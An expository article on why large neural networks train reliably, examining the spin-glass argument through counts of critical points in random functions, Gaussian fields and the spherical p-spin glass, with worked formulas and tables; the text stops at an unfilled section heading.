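# Exponentially many critical points in neural-network loss landscapes and the spin-glass analogy

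## What the argument says and the terms it uses

A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs on a set of examples are from the correct ones. Copies of a large network usually end at similar losses even when they start with quite different weights. The small networks of the 1980s and 1990s were much less dependable. A well-known explanation of this difference, from 2014 and 2015, borrows from the physics of spin glasses, a kind of disordered magnet, and relies on counting the points where the loss has no slope.

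A rough form of the later argument appeared in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), which described back-propagation, now the standard way of computing how the loss responds to each weight in a layered network. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams acknowledged that training could get stuck, but they had seen this only in networks with "just enough connections to perform the task". They guessed that a few extra connections add dimensions to the space of weights, and that these dimensions open paths around the barriers.

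Kolen and Pollack reported less reassuring results in *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*. They trained a network with nine weights on exclusive-or, where the right output is 1 only if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and gave each run up to 50,000 passes through the four possible examples. Few runs failed when they drew the initial weights from a narrow range around zero (0.5 or less either way). When the range was between 2 and 4, the failure rate ranged from 5 to 50 per cent. They attributed the good results of 1986 to everyone's habit of starting with small weights. Any claim about random starts still depends on the distribution from which the weights are drawn.

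By the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had given up on neural networks, partly because they feared that training would end in poor solutions, as LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) recall. Large networks removed much of that fear because in practice, LeCun and colleagues write, "the system nearly always reaches solutions of very similar quality", regardless of the initial conditions. In *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015) try to explain this observation, which they state in terms of performance on a test set of examples the network did not see in training. Their explanation, however, concerns the training loss, and a low training loss does not guarantee good performance on new examples.

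### Critical points and their index

The loss landscape is the loss seen as a function of all the network's weights, with the data held fixed. For a network with N weights it is a surface over an N-dimensional space. Gradient descent moves downhill on this surface. It computes the gradient, the vector of first derivatives, which points in the direction of steepest ascent, and takes a small step the opposite way:

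w → w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the vector of weights, L is the loss and η is the step size. Most practitioners use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time and so follows a noisier path.

At a critical point the gradient is zero, so plain gradient descent stops. The type of critical point depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose eigenvalues give the curvature in N perpendicular directions. The index is the number of negative eigenvalues, which is the number of these directions in which the surface curves downwards. The index fraction is the index divided by N. If no eigenvalue is zero, a critical point of index 0 is a local minimum, one of index N is a local maximum, and any other is a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others.

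The simplest saddle is L(x, y) = x² − y². Its gradient is (2x, −2y), which vanishes only at the origin, and its Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so the index is 1 and the index fraction is one half. Suppose descent starts at x = 1, y = 0.001. It first heads almost straight for the saddle, because x shrinks quickly while y is still tiny. But y grows in proportion to its size, so the path eventually turns and moves away from the saddle along the y direction. Descent ends at the saddle only if y starts at exactly zero. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the same behavior with 5x² − y², which curves down along y more gently than it curves up along x. Descent from almost any start escapes this saddle too, but the saddle can slow training considerably.

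A local minimum is spurious if it is not a global minimum, however small the difference in loss, and bad if its loss is well above the global minimum. If the lowest possible loss is 0.0100, a local minimum at 0.0101 is spurious but not bad, because the difference would rarely matter in practice. According to the spin-glass argument, large networks may have enormous numbers of spurious minima but do not have many bad ones. A proof that some network has a spurious local minimum therefore does not refute the argument unless the minimum is also bad.

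### A function with a million critical points

Take the function

f(x) = Σ cos(xᵢ)

with i running from 1 to N, and let each variable range over one period, from −π to π. The derivative with respect to xᵢ is −sin(xᵢ), so at a critical point every variable is at 0 or at π (which is the same place as −π). Two choices for each of N variables make 2^N critical points. The Hessian is diagonal with entries −cos(xᵢ), which is −1 for a variable at 0 and +1 for a variable at π. The index k is thus the number of variables at 0, and C(N,k) critical points, the number of ways to choose k things out of N, have that index. Each variable at 0 adds 1 to the function and each variable at π subtracts 1, so the value at a critical point of index k is 2k − N.

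For N = 20 the total is 1,048,576. A few rows show how they are spread:

| Index k | Number of critical points | Value of f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the minimum) | 1 | −20 |
| 1 | 20 | −18 |
| 2 | 190 | −16 |
| 5 | 15,504 | −10 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0 |
| 15 | 15,504 | 10 |
| 20 (the maximum) | 1 | 20 |

The value rises with the index, the great majority of critical points are saddles with intermediate values, and there is only one minimum. Picking one of the million critical points at random is like tossing twenty fair coins to decide the sign of each eigenvalue, and it gives the minimum only if all twenty signs are positive.

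This problem is nonetheless very easy for gradient descent. Each variable moves independently, away from 0 and towards π. A random start leads to the global minimum with probability 1, because gradient descent converges to a saddle only if some variable starts at exactly 0. The saddles also cause little delay. Among N randomly placed variables, the one closest to 0 is typically about π/N away, and the time it needs to move away grows only logarithmically with N. So having exponentially many critical points does not by itself make a problem hard for gradient descent.

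The cosine function is artificial, but published papers study similar functions. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Gradient Descent* (2018) analyses how fast gradient descent from a random start reaches a minimum of a function on the sphere in n dimensions. The function has 2n minima, all of them global, 2^n maxima and exponentially many saddles. Other problems have exponentially many minima. *Exponentially Many Local Minima for Single Neurons* proves that the loss of one neuron with d inputs, given n suitably chosen training examples, can have ⌊n/d⌋^d local minima, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Ten examples with two inputs each are enough for 25 local minima. A single neuron is the smallest possible network, so many minima are possible without many weights. The proof uses examples that no setting of the weights can fit.

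### Spin glasses

A spin glass is a magnetic material in which the atoms' small magnets, or spins, pull on one another in conflicting ways. Copper with a little manganese dissolved in it is a standard example. Some pairs of spins, at random, have lower energy when they point the same way, and others when they point opposite ways. No arrangement gives every pair its lower energy. Three spins are enough to show the conflict. If every pair has lower energy when opposed, at least one pair must still point the same way, and six of the eight possible arrangements tie for the lowest energy. With very many spins, there are many more conflicts. When the material cools, the spins freeze into a disordered pattern, like the positions of atoms in window glass, which is why it is called a glass.

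Physicists treat the energy of such a system as a random function of very many variables. A cooling material moves towards lower energy, and local minima trap it on the way. To study where this happens, physicists count the function's critical points, which they usually call stationary points. *The high-dimensional landscapes paradigm* (Ros and Fyodorov, 2022) explains that the number of critical points at each height and index shows how deep the system can descend before it meets local minima. These numbers usually grow exponentially with the number of variables, and physicists call the growth rate the complexity.

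It matters a great deal whether the numerous critical points are minima or saddles. In *The density of stationary points in a high-dimensional random energy landscape*, Fyodorov, Sommers and Williams found that glassy behaviour in their model came with exponentially many stationary points, but not necessarily exponentially many minima. In *High-dimensional random landscapes*, Ros (2025) compares two problems that involve finding a hidden vector in noisy data. If the data form a matrix, all critical points except the lowest are saddles. The search is then easy in the technical sense that the time needed grows no faster than a power of the number of variables, though it can still be slow. If the data form an array with three or more indices, local minima can proliferate and the search becomes hard, with the time needed growing exponentially.

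Using spin glasses to model why training succeeds is somewhat odd, because Ros gives glasses as the prototype of a system that fails to reach its lowest energy. The two uses are compatible because they apply different standards of success. A physicist looking for the ground state, the state of lowest energy, counts any trap above it as a failure. Someone training a network needs only a low loss, so getting trapped is acceptable if all the traps have close to the lowest possible loss. The argument therefore depends on how close they are.

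### The four links

Put together, the explanation is a chain:

1. A random function of very many variables has exponentially many critical points. The high ones are almost all saddle points, and the local minima lie close to the lowest value.
2. The loss of a large network resembles such a function.
3. Gradient descent gets past the high saddle points and comes to rest only low down.
4. All the low resting places have about the same loss, so it hardly matters where training starts.

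The argument's proponents disagree on some details. Choromanska and colleagues argue that descent ends in a band of low loss where local minima far outnumber saddles. LeCun and colleagues describe a landscape full of saddle points with only a few downward directions, almost all at very similar losses, and conclude that it matters little which one the algorithm gets stuck at. Dauphin and colleagues use the same statistics to argue nearly the opposite, that saddles are the main obstacle to training because the plateaus around them slow descent and can look like local minima. They propose a new algorithm to escape saddles faster.

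The statement about random functions is mathematical and can be proved for a precisely defined class of functions. The intuition is to treat the sign of each curvature at a critical point as a coin toss. Dauphin and colleagues point out that a random function of one variable has minima and maxima but practically never a saddle, whereas in many dimensions the curvatures at a critical point are exponentially unlikely to all be positive unless the point is already near the bottom. The coin toss is only an analogy, because the curvatures are eigenvalues of a random matrix, which are not independent, and because the chance that a critical point is a minimum also depends on the function's value there.

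Theorems about random functions cannot settle whether network losses resemble such functions, because a network's loss comes from a particular architecture and particular data. Dauphin and colleagues raised this question and tested it on small networks. Choromanska and colleagues derived a spin-glass energy from a simplified network, but acknowledged that the connection relied on "possibly unrealistic assumptions". More than a decade later, Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, still describe those assumptions as unverified for the architectures people use. They also note that the critical points of the usual spin-glass models are isolated, while the global minima of networks with many more weights than the data require typically form connected valleys, partly because some changes to the weights leave the network's output exactly the same.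 It is therefore not always clear what to count in a real network.

Even a complete and correct count of critical points would not determine how gradient descent behaves. The count weights every critical point equally, but training is not equally likely to end at each one. Some minima attract descent from a large region and others from a tiny one, so most runs could in principle end at a rare kind of minimum. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured, with support from experiments, that stochastic gradient descent ends in the low band.

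The last link does not hold in reverse, because training runs can agree even when the minima they reach are high. A small change to the cosine example shows this. Suppose each of N variables has two valleys of equal width, one with its floor at 0 and the other with its floor at 1, and the contributions are added up. The sum has 2^N local minima, the lowest of which has the value 0. From a random start, each variable falls into either valley with probability one half, so the final value is about N/2, with a standard deviation of √N/2. For N = 10,000, that is 5,000 give or take 50. The runs agree to within about one per cent, but they all end in bad local minima. This sort of agreement needs only a large number of roughly independent contributions that average out. Repeated training can establish that the starting point hardly matters, but explaining why requires evidence about the landscape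 and the path that descent takes through it.

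## Counting the critical points of random functions

The argument about neural networks starts from a result about random functions, which relies on the much older Kac–Rice formula. Marc Kac introduced the method in 1943 to find the average number of real roots of a random polynomial, and Stephen Rice applied it to the zeros of random Gaussian functions (Pacco, 2025, *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes*). For example, a polynomial of degree 100 with independent standard normal coefficients has about 3.6 real roots on average. Researchers now use the formula to count critical points in any number of dimensions.

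### The formula, term by term

Take a function f of one variable and count the points where it equals zero. Imagine a spike of width w and height 1/w centred on zero, and integrate the spike evaluated at f(x) as x moves along the line. Near a root where f has slope s, the value f(x) stays inside the spike over a stretch of length w/|s|, so that root contributes 1/|s| to the integral. Multiplying by the slope's absolute value makes every root contribute exactly 1. In the limit of an infinitely narrow spike, written δ,

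number of roots = ∫ δ(f(x)) |f′(x)| dx.

A critical point is a root of the gradient, which means N equations in N unknowns. The determinant of the Hessian, the product of its eigenvalues, takes over the role of the slope. It measures how fast the gradient sweeps through zero as x moves. Bray and Dean (2006), in *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, add two more factors, one for the value of the function φ and one for the index:

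𝒩(α, ε) = ∫ δ(∇φ(x)) · |det H(x)| · δ(φ(x) − Nε) · δ(I(x) − Nα) dx

The first factor keeps only points with zero gradient, and the second makes each count once. The third keeps those whose energy (physicists' term for the function's value) is Nε, so ε is the energy per dimension. In the last factor, I(x) is the index of the Hessian H(x), so α is the index fraction. To count only minima, *High-Dimensional Random Fields and Random Matrix Theory* (Fyodorov, 2013) uses a factor that equals 1 when every eigenvalue of H(x) is positive and 0 otherwise.

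The absolute value around the determinant complicates calculations but is essential, because without it a critical point would count as +1 if its index is even and −1 if it is odd. For the sum of twenty cosines, the total would be (1 − 1)²⁰ = 0 instead of more than a million. Kent-Dobias (2026), in *Stationary point complexity via minimal supersymmetry breaking*, calls removing the absolute value "a disaster" because on a closed space such as a sphere, the result depends only on the shape of the space, not the function.

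For a random function, one averages the integral over all possible draws of the function. This requires only the joint distribution of the value, gradient and Hessian at a single point. The average count can be much larger than the typical count, because rare draws may have enormous numbers of critical points.

### Energy and index in a Gaussian random field

A Gaussian random field is a random function whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. Bray and Dean take one with mean zero and a correlation that depends only on distance:

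⟨φ(x)φ(y)⟩ = N f(|x − y|²/2N)

The brackets denote an average over draws. At any given point the field is typically of size √N, so an energy proportional to N is an extreme value whose probability falls exponentially in N. But the field is defined on a domain of volume Lᴺ, where L is the domain's characteristic length, and this volume is also exponential in N. If the domain is large enough, extreme values occur somewhere in it.

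Two properties of Gaussian fields make the average tractable. At any point the gradient is independent of both the value and the Hessian, so the factor for the gradient separates from the rest and is easy to evaluate. The Hessian also has a simple structure, which Fyodorov, in *Complexity of Random Energy Landscapes* (2004), used to count the critical points exactly in any dimension:

H = H₀ + Jt·1

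H₀ is a symmetric Gaussian random matrix with independent entries, apart from the symmetry, and twice the variance on the diagonal. J is the square root of f″(0), the second derivative of f at zero, 1 is the identity matrix, and t is a single Gaussian number with variance 1/N. When N is large, a histogram of the eigenvalues of H₀ has the shape of half an ellipse, called a semicircle, running from −2J to 2J. Adding t shifts the semicircle left or right without changing its shape.

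Fyodorov then averaged the absolute determinant, which is the product of the distances between a fixed number and each of the N eigenvalues. The probability density of a random matrix's eigenvalues contains a similar product, with one distance for each pair of eigenvalues, so the fixed number can be treated as one more eigenvalue. This reduces the average to the eigenvalue density of a plain random matrix with N + 1 rows, which was already known.

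Energy enters because it is correlated with the shift. Where the field is unusually high it tends to curve downwards, as it must fall back towards its average nearby, and so the semicircle moves towards negative values. Where the field is unusually low, the semicircle moves the other way. Bray and Dean find that the average count grows as exp(NΣ(α, ε)). With energies in units of √f(0), their complexity can be written as

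Σ(α, ε) = C − ε²/(2(1 + r)) − ((1 + r)/(1 − r)) · (m − ε/ε_c)²

C grows with the size of the domain. The number r = f′(0)²/(f(0)f″(0)) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the shape of the correlation. m is the position of the semicircle's centre, defined so that m = 0 puts half the eigenvalues below zero and m = 1 puts the whole semicircle just above zero. Each index fraction corresponds to one value of m. The critical energy is ε_c = −(√r + 1/√r).

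The second term is the price of an energy far from the average, and the last is the price of an index that does not suit the energy. At a given energy the last term vanishes when m = ε/ε_c. Nearly all critical points at that energy therefore have the index fraction

α = (2/π) ∫ √(1 − y²) dy, with y running from ε/ε_c to 1.

This is the curve of index against energy that Dauphin and colleagues took as their starting point. Some values, with the number of downward directions for N = 100:

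| Energy ε | Index fraction α | Negative eigenvalues out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ε_c | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 ε_c | 0.019 | 2 |
| 0.8 ε_c | 0.052 | 5 |
| 0.5 ε_c | 0.196 | 20 |
| 0 (the average) | 0.5 | 50 |
| −0.5 ε_c | 0.804 | 80 |
| −ε_c | 1 | 100 |

Below ε_c, which is negative, nearly all critical points are minima, and above −ε_c nearly all are maxima. Just above ε_c the index fraction rises slowly at first:

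α ≈ (4√2/3π) · |(ε − ε_c)/ε_c|^(3/2)

The power 3/2 comes from the edge of the semicircle, where the density of eigenvalues vanishes as a square root. When that edge moves slightly below zero, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues become negative. Doubling the distance from the critical energy multiplies the index by about 2.8.

Computer studies of glass-forming liquids had mostly found a linear relation between energy and index instead, for index fractions up to about 0.1. Bray and Dean suggest that real glass formers may have a different landscape from a Gaussian field, or that the searches may have been biased. The researchers first brought the system to equilibrium, then froze it and looked for critical points nearby. This favours critical points near the states the system usually occupies, whereas the Kac–Rice formula counts all critical points equally. Searches on neural networks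 that start from points along a training run may have the same bias.

### The coin toss corrected

If the signs of the N eigenvalues really were coin tosses, all of them would be positive with probability 2⁻ᴺ. Dean and Majumdar, in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices* (2006), calculate the probability for a plain Gaussian matrix such as H₀ and find that it falls much faster, as

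exp(−cN²), with c = (ln 3)/4 ≈ 0.2747.

The calculation treats the eigenvalues as electric charges on a line that repel one another. Making them all positive requires pushing half the charges across zero and squeezing all of them into a smaller space, where they pile up against the barrier at zero. N charges form about N²/2 repelling pairs, which is why the exponent contains N² instead of N. A simulation with matrices of up to about 30 rows gave 0.2755 for the constant.

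If Hessians at critical points were plain random matrices, minima would be extremely rare. A Gaussian field is more likely to produce a minimum because it can shift the whole semicircle of eigenvalues without squeezing it. The centre has to move from 0 to 2J, so t must be about 2. Since t has variance 1/N, the probability of this at an arbitrary point is about exp(−N·2²/2) = e^(−2N). The probability is higher at a critical point, because the determinant in the Kac–Rice formula gives more weight to places where the gradient changes quickly. Moving the semicircle clear of zero makes the determinant about eᴺ times larger. Together these factors give e^(−2N) · eᴺ = e⁻ᴺ, which is Bray and Dean's result for the fraction of all critical points that are minima.

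For N = 100, the leading terms give very different numbers:

| Model of the Hessian | Chance that all eigenvalues are positive | For N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent coin tosses | 2⁻ᴺ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Plain Gaussian matrix | exp(−0.2747N²) | about 10⁻¹¹⁹³ |
| Gaussian field, arbitrary point | e^(−2N) | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| Gaussian field, critical point | e⁻ᴺ | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

These formulas leave out smaller terms in the exponents, which can change the figures by several powers of ten or more, but not by enough to bring the figure for the plain matrix close to the others.

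The coin-toss estimate is thus better than the one based on plain random matrices, although for the wrong reason. It is exact in one dimension, where minima and maxima alternate. It is also exact on average in two dimensions, where counting minima and maxima as +1 and saddles as −1 gives an average total of zero, so half of all critical points are saddles and, by symmetry, a quarter are minima. *Counting Vacua in Random Landscapes* (2016) puts the ratio of saddles to minima in Gaussian random fields at roughly 2ᴺ, and likewise rejects the plain random-matrix estimate because the entries of a Hessian are not independent. Bray and Dean's eᴺ is the limiting rate as N becomes large.

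### Where most of the minima lie

An early version of the article by Dauphin and colleagues, *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* (2014), wrongly infers from the curve of index against energy that a random Gaussian error function "has no local minima with high error". The curve gives only the usual index of a critical point at each energy, so it shows that a critical point at high energy is almost certainly a saddle. But if there are exponentially many critical points at that energy, even an exponentially small share of them can be a large number of minima.

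Bray and Dean also find that most minima have energy close to ε_m = −2√r, in the same units as before. This is never below the critical energy ε_c and is generally above it. So most minima lie at energies where saddles outnumber them, and minima outnumber saddles only at lower energies, where there are fewer minima.

In *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, Azaïs and Delmas (2025) work through an example with a Matérn correlation, a standard choice in spatial statistics, for which r = 2/3. The critical energy is −2.04, and most minima have energies near −1.63. With N = 100, Bray and Dean's formula implies that only about two in a billion critical points at energy −1.63 are minima. Yet only about one minimum in 70 billion lies below the critical energy.

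The distance between the typical minimum and the lowest one depends on the size of the domain. Azaïs and Delmas count critical points of each fixed index (0, 1, 2 and so on) and find three regimes. For a ball in the Matérn example, the regimes change at radii of about 1.92 and 2.47 times the correlation's range.

In a ball of radius less than 1.92, the average number of critical points of any fixed index, including minima, falls exponentially with the dimension N. The interior then almost certainly contains no minimum, and the lowest value is on the boundary. Saddles whose index is proportional to N can still be exponentially numerous. *Replica Symmetry Breaking Condition Exposed by Random Matrix Calculation of Landscape Complexity* (Fyodorov and Williams, 2007) shows that in a ball with hard walls and radius R, the complexity of all critical points is ln(R/R_cr) and that of minima is ln(R/R_cr)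 − 1, where R_cr is the radius at which critical points start to proliferate. Minima therefore proliferate only once R exceeds e ≈ 2.72 times R_cr.

For radii between 1.92 and 2.47, there are exponentially many minima, all above the critical energy. The number of saddles of any fixed index, such as 1 or 2, grows at the same exponential rate as the number of minima. These saddles also extend down to the same lowest energy as the minima, which is −1.89 for a radius of 2.12, so a low energy does not distinguish minima from saddles of fixed index.

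The layering that the argument about networks relies on appears only in larger balls. For a radius of 20, the formulas of Azaïs and Delmas give −3.07 for the lowest minima, −2.98 for the lowest saddles of index 1 and −2.94 for the lowest of index 2. Nearly all critical points between −3.07 and −2.98 are minima. But the great majority of minima are still near −1.63, about half as deep as the deepest ones, and Bray and Dean's formula gives exponentially many minima up to about −0.38. A ball of radius greater than about 105 would contain minima even above the field's average value.

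A minimum half as deep as the lowest is bad by any reasonable standard. This model therefore supports the claim that nearly all high critical points are saddles, but contradicts the claim that nearly all minima are close to the lowest value. The second claim needs a different random function, or at least a restricted domain. Choromanska and colleagues used the spherical p-spin glass, whose domain is a sphere.

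### Adding a confining potential

Instead of a wall, one can keep the variables from wandering off by adding a bowl to the random function:

E(x) = (μ/2)|x|² + φ(x)

Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, adds a term of the same form to a network's loss, although the results below hold only for Gaussian fields. When μ is very large the bowl overwhelms the randomness and there is one critical point, a minimum. When μ is small the randomness wins. Fyodorov's calculation of 2004 shows that for large N the change is sharp. It occurs at μ_c = J, which is half the distance from the centre of the semicircle to its edge. Below this value the complexity of all critical points is

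Σ = ½(μ²/μ_c² − 1) − ln(μ/μ_c),

and above it the complexity is zero. Zero complexity by itself would still allow a number of critical points that grows more slowly than exponentially. *Glass--like transition described by toppling of stability hierarchy* (2021) gives the stronger statement that above μ_c the probability of more than one critical point tends to zero as N grows. Gradient descent then reaches the same minimum from every start, apart from any exceptional case, and the reason is that there is only one. A very large number of variables is thus not enough to make a random function complicated.

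In *Replica Symmetry Breaking Condition Exposed by Random Matrix Calculation of Landscape Complexity*, Fyodorov and Williams also count the minima. The complexity of minima is smaller than that of all critical points by (1 − μ/μ_c)². At μ = μ_c/2 and N = 100, the leading terms give about 7 × 10¹³ critical points, of which about 900 are minima. Minima therefore make up a fraction e⁻²⁵ of the total, compared with e⁻¹⁰⁰ when there is no bowl. As μ approaches μ_c from below, the only critical points that remain exponentially numerous are those with an index fraction close to zero, so at a typical critical point only a small fraction of directions lead downward.

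Fyodorov and Williams prove that for a broad class of smooth confining potentials, minima become exponentially numerous under exactly the same condition as critical points in general, whereas with hard walls the two thresholds differ. Their numbers still grow at different rates as μ falls below μ_c. Just below μ_c, the complexity of all critical points is about (1 − μ/μ_c)², while that of minima is about a third of (1 − μ/μ_c)³.

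The threshold is sharp only in the limit of infinite dimension. *Critical Behaviour of the Number of Minima of a Random Landscape* (2012) shows that in N dimensions the average number of minima falls from exponentially many to about one over a range of μ whose width, relative to μ_c, scales as N^(−1/3). N^(−1/3) is about 0.2 when N is a hundred and 0.01 when N is a million.

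## The landscape of the spherical spin glass

Unlike a Gaussian field on a large ball, the spherical p-spin glass that Choromanska and colleagues used practically never has minima above a certain energy. Its variables are N real numbers σ₁, …, σ_N, the spins, whose squares add up to N, so every configuration is a point on a sphere of radius √N. The energy is a random polynomial in which each term multiplies p spins. For p = 3 it is

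H(σ) = (1/N) Σ J_ijk σᵢ σⱼ σₖ

where i, j and k each run from 1 to N and the coefficients J_ijk are independent standard normal numbers. For general p the factor in front is N^(−(p−1)/2).

The energies of two configurations have covariance N·Rᵖ, where the overlap R is 1 for identical configurations and 0 for perpendicular ones. As in the Gaussian field, the extremes are proportional to N, so all energies below are per dimension, u = H/N. The sphere's radius is fixed in this model, but changing the degree p has a similar effect to changing the radius. At an overlap of 0.9, two energies have a correlation of 0.73 if p = 3 but only 0.35 if p = 10. A higher degree divides the sphere into more regions that are nearly independent, which allows more critical points and deeper minima. If p = 2, the critical points are the eigenvectors of a random matrix, and there are only 2N of them, so the interesting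 cases start at p = 3.

### Why high minima are so rare

A Gaussian field can produce a minimum at high energy because the semicircle of Hessian eigenvalues can shift as a whole, even when the energy stays the same. In the p-spin model the energy fixes the shift. Every term of the polynomial has degree p, so the slope along the radius is exactly p times the energy (Euler's identity). A path that stays on the sphere keeps bending towards the centre, and this bending adds −pu to the curvature in every direction. The rest of the Hessian is a plain Gaussian matrix, with eigenvalues between −2√(p(p−1)) and 2√(p(p−1)). The whole semicircle therefore lies above zero only if u is below −E∞, where

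E∞ = 2√((p−1)/p).

For p = 3 the semicircle has a half-width of 4.90 and its centre is at 3|u|, so the threshold energy −E∞ is −4.90/3 = −1.633. Above the threshold, the typical index fraction follows the same semicircle rule as in the Gaussian field, with −E∞ in place of ε_c. A minimum there would need a random matrix with all its eigenvalues on one side of zero. *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses* (Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý, 2010) proves that the probability of at least one critical point of fixed index lying above the threshold by any fixed margin falls at least as fast as exp(−cN²) for some positive c.

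Their proof turns the Kac–Rice formula into an exact identity. The average number of critical points of index k is

2√(2/p) · (p−1)^(N/2) · E[exp(−N(p−2)λ_k²/(2p))].

Here E is an average over plain Gaussian matrices, scaled so that the semicircle runs from −√2 to √2, and λ_k is the matrix's (k+1)-th smallest eigenvalue. Each value of λ_k corresponds to critical points of energy u = λ_k·√(2(p−1)/p), so the edge of the semicircle corresponds to the threshold.

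Eigenvalues near zero make the exponential factor close to 1, so the total number of critical points grows as (p−1)^(N/2), which gives a complexity of ½ ln(p−1). For a fixed k, λ_k is at the edge of the spectrum, where the exponential factor is exp(−N(p−2)/p). The complexity of minima, and of saddles of any fixed index, is therefore ½ ln(p−1) − (p−2)/p.

Energies below the threshold require eigenvalues outside the semicircle. A minimum needs one such eigenvalue and a saddle of index k needs k + 1, since k others must be lower still. Each costs a factor exp(−N·I(u)), so the complexity of critical points of index k with energy below u is

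Σ_k(u) = ½ ln(p−1) − (p−2)u²/(4(p−1)) − (k+1)·I(u), for u ≤ −E∞,

I(u) = (2/E∞²) ∫ √(z² − E∞²) dz, with z running from E∞ to |u|.

Σ_k stays constant above the threshold −E∞ because practically no more points of index k appear there. The complexity of all critical points equals Σ₀ below the threshold, where nearly all of them are minima. This total complexity follows the same formula without the I term between −E∞ and 0, and stays constant at positive energies.

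The article by Choromanska and colleagues misprints this theorem. Above the threshold, it subtracts (p−2)/(4(p−1)) instead of the original theorem's (p−2)/p, which is the only value that makes the two pieces of the formula meet at −E∞. For p = 3, the misprint would raise the complexity of minima from 0.013 to 0.222.

### Layers and worked numbers

The energy at which Σ_k reaches zero is written −E_k. For p = 3, E₀ = 1.657, E₁ = 1.653 and E₂ = 1.650, and the sequence decreases to E∞ = 1.633. Auffinger and colleagues prove that critical points of index k or more are exponentially unlikely below −E_k. The bottom of the landscape therefore has layers. Between −E₀ and −E₁ there are only minima, saddles of index 1 can occur from −E₁ upwards, saddles of index 2 from −E₂ upwards, and so on.

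Within the layers, minima greatly outnumber saddles. With p = 3 and N = 10,000, the leading terms give about 10¹⁸ minima below an energy of −1.65, against 10¹⁰ saddles of index 1 and about ten of index 2. This difference disappears at the threshold, where I(u) is zero and every fixed index has the same complexity. Most minima are also near the threshold.

How close the minima are to the ground state depends on p:

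| p | Threshold −E∞ | Ground state −E₀ | Gap as a share of E₀ | Complexity of all critical points | Complexity of minima |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.633 | −1.657 | 1.4% | 0.347 | 0.013 |
| 4 | −1.732 | −1.794 | 3.5% | 0.549 | 0.049 |
| 10 | −1.897 | −2.135 | 11% | 1.099 | 0.299 |
| 100 | −1.990 | −2.731 | 27% | 2.298 | 1.318 |

For p = 3, it is fair to say that all minima lie close to the lowest value, but for p = 10 the typical minimum is a ninth shallower than the deepest one. As p grows further, the threshold approaches −2 while the ground state energy keeps falling, so the gap widens very slowly towards 100 per cent of the ground state energy. In the argument about networks, p stands for the number of layers, so the model, taken literally, implies that typical minima are proportionally further from the lowest value in deep networks than in shallow ones.

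Minima are a tiny fraction of the critical points at every p. In 1,000 dimensions, the leading terms for p = 3 give about 10¹⁵⁰ critical points and fewer than a million minima. For p = 10, they give about 10⁴⁷⁷ critical points and 10¹³⁰ minima. The fraction that are minima is exp(−N(p−2)/p), which approaches Bray and Dean's e⁻ᴺ for large p.

The estimate of a million minima is too low for a system of 1,000 dimensions, because the leading term is so small that the neglected factors dominate. The exact identity, combined with the known statistics of the smallest eigenvalue of a random matrix, gives an average of roughly 10¹⁰ minima for p = 3. Many of these lie slightly above the threshold, by a margin that shrinks as N grows. Including the neglected factors multiplies the total number of critical points by only about a hundred.

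### Average and typical counts

All these complexities describe averages over random draws of the coefficients, and an average can be very different from the count in a typical draw. Suppose a count equals e^(2N) with probability e^(−N) and is otherwise zero. Its average is e^N, yet almost every draw has a count of zero. Physicists call the growth rate of the average count the annealed complexity, and the growth rate of the typical count the quenched complexity. Kent-Dobias notes that researchers rarely count the critical points of one specific function, because the average is much easier to compute.

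If the average number of critical points of some kind is exponentially small, a typical draw has none, because the probability that a count is at least 1 is never more than its average. This shows that, in a typical draw, nothing lies below −E₀, saddles of index k do not occur below −E_k, and minima do not occur above the threshold. It does not show that a typical draw contains the minima in the band. Auffinger and colleagues used the Parisi formula, an independently proved result about spin glasses, to confirm that −E₀ is the true ground state energy, but only for even p of 4 or more. They left the typical number of minima as a conjecture.

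Subag (2015), in *The complexity of spherical p-spin models*, showed that the average count is typical in the band by computing the average of the squared count. If this is close to the square of the average, nearly every draw has about the average number of critical points. The squared count is the number of pairs of critical points, so Subag grouped the pairs by overlap and determined which overlap contributes most. At energies above −√(2(p−1)ln(p−1)/(p−2)), perpendicular pairs, which behave almost independently, contribute most. At lower energies, pairs at nearly the same or opposite positions would contribute most, and the average would no longer be reliable. For p = 3, this limit is −1.665, just below the ground state energy of −1.657, so the average is reliable throughout the band.

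The result holds for every p ≥ 3. For any energy strictly between −E₀ and −E∞, the number of critical points below it, divided by the average number, tends to 1 as N grows. Nearly all these points are minima, so the average number of minima is also the typical number. For counts that extend above the threshold −E∞, Subag proved a weaker result, which rules out only that exponentially rare draws of the landscape dominate the average. A later review, *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* (Subag, 2026), reports that Subag and Zeitouni have since proved full concentration for these counts when p ≥ 32.

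This agreement holds only in particular models. In some mixed models, whose energy is a sum of terms of different degrees, the average number of critical points below certain energies is exponentially large, even though the probability of finding any there tends to zero.

The review also describes the lowest minima of the pure model, which lie in almost perpendicular directions, so knowing one gives practically no help in finding another. Their energies differ by amounts that do not grow with N. For p = 3, the lowest and second-lowest differ by about 1.6 on average, when the total energy in 1,000 dimensions is about −1,657. A search that reaches any of the lowest few therefore ends up with an energy close to the global minimum, but it is difficult to get anywhere near them.

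### Where descent ends

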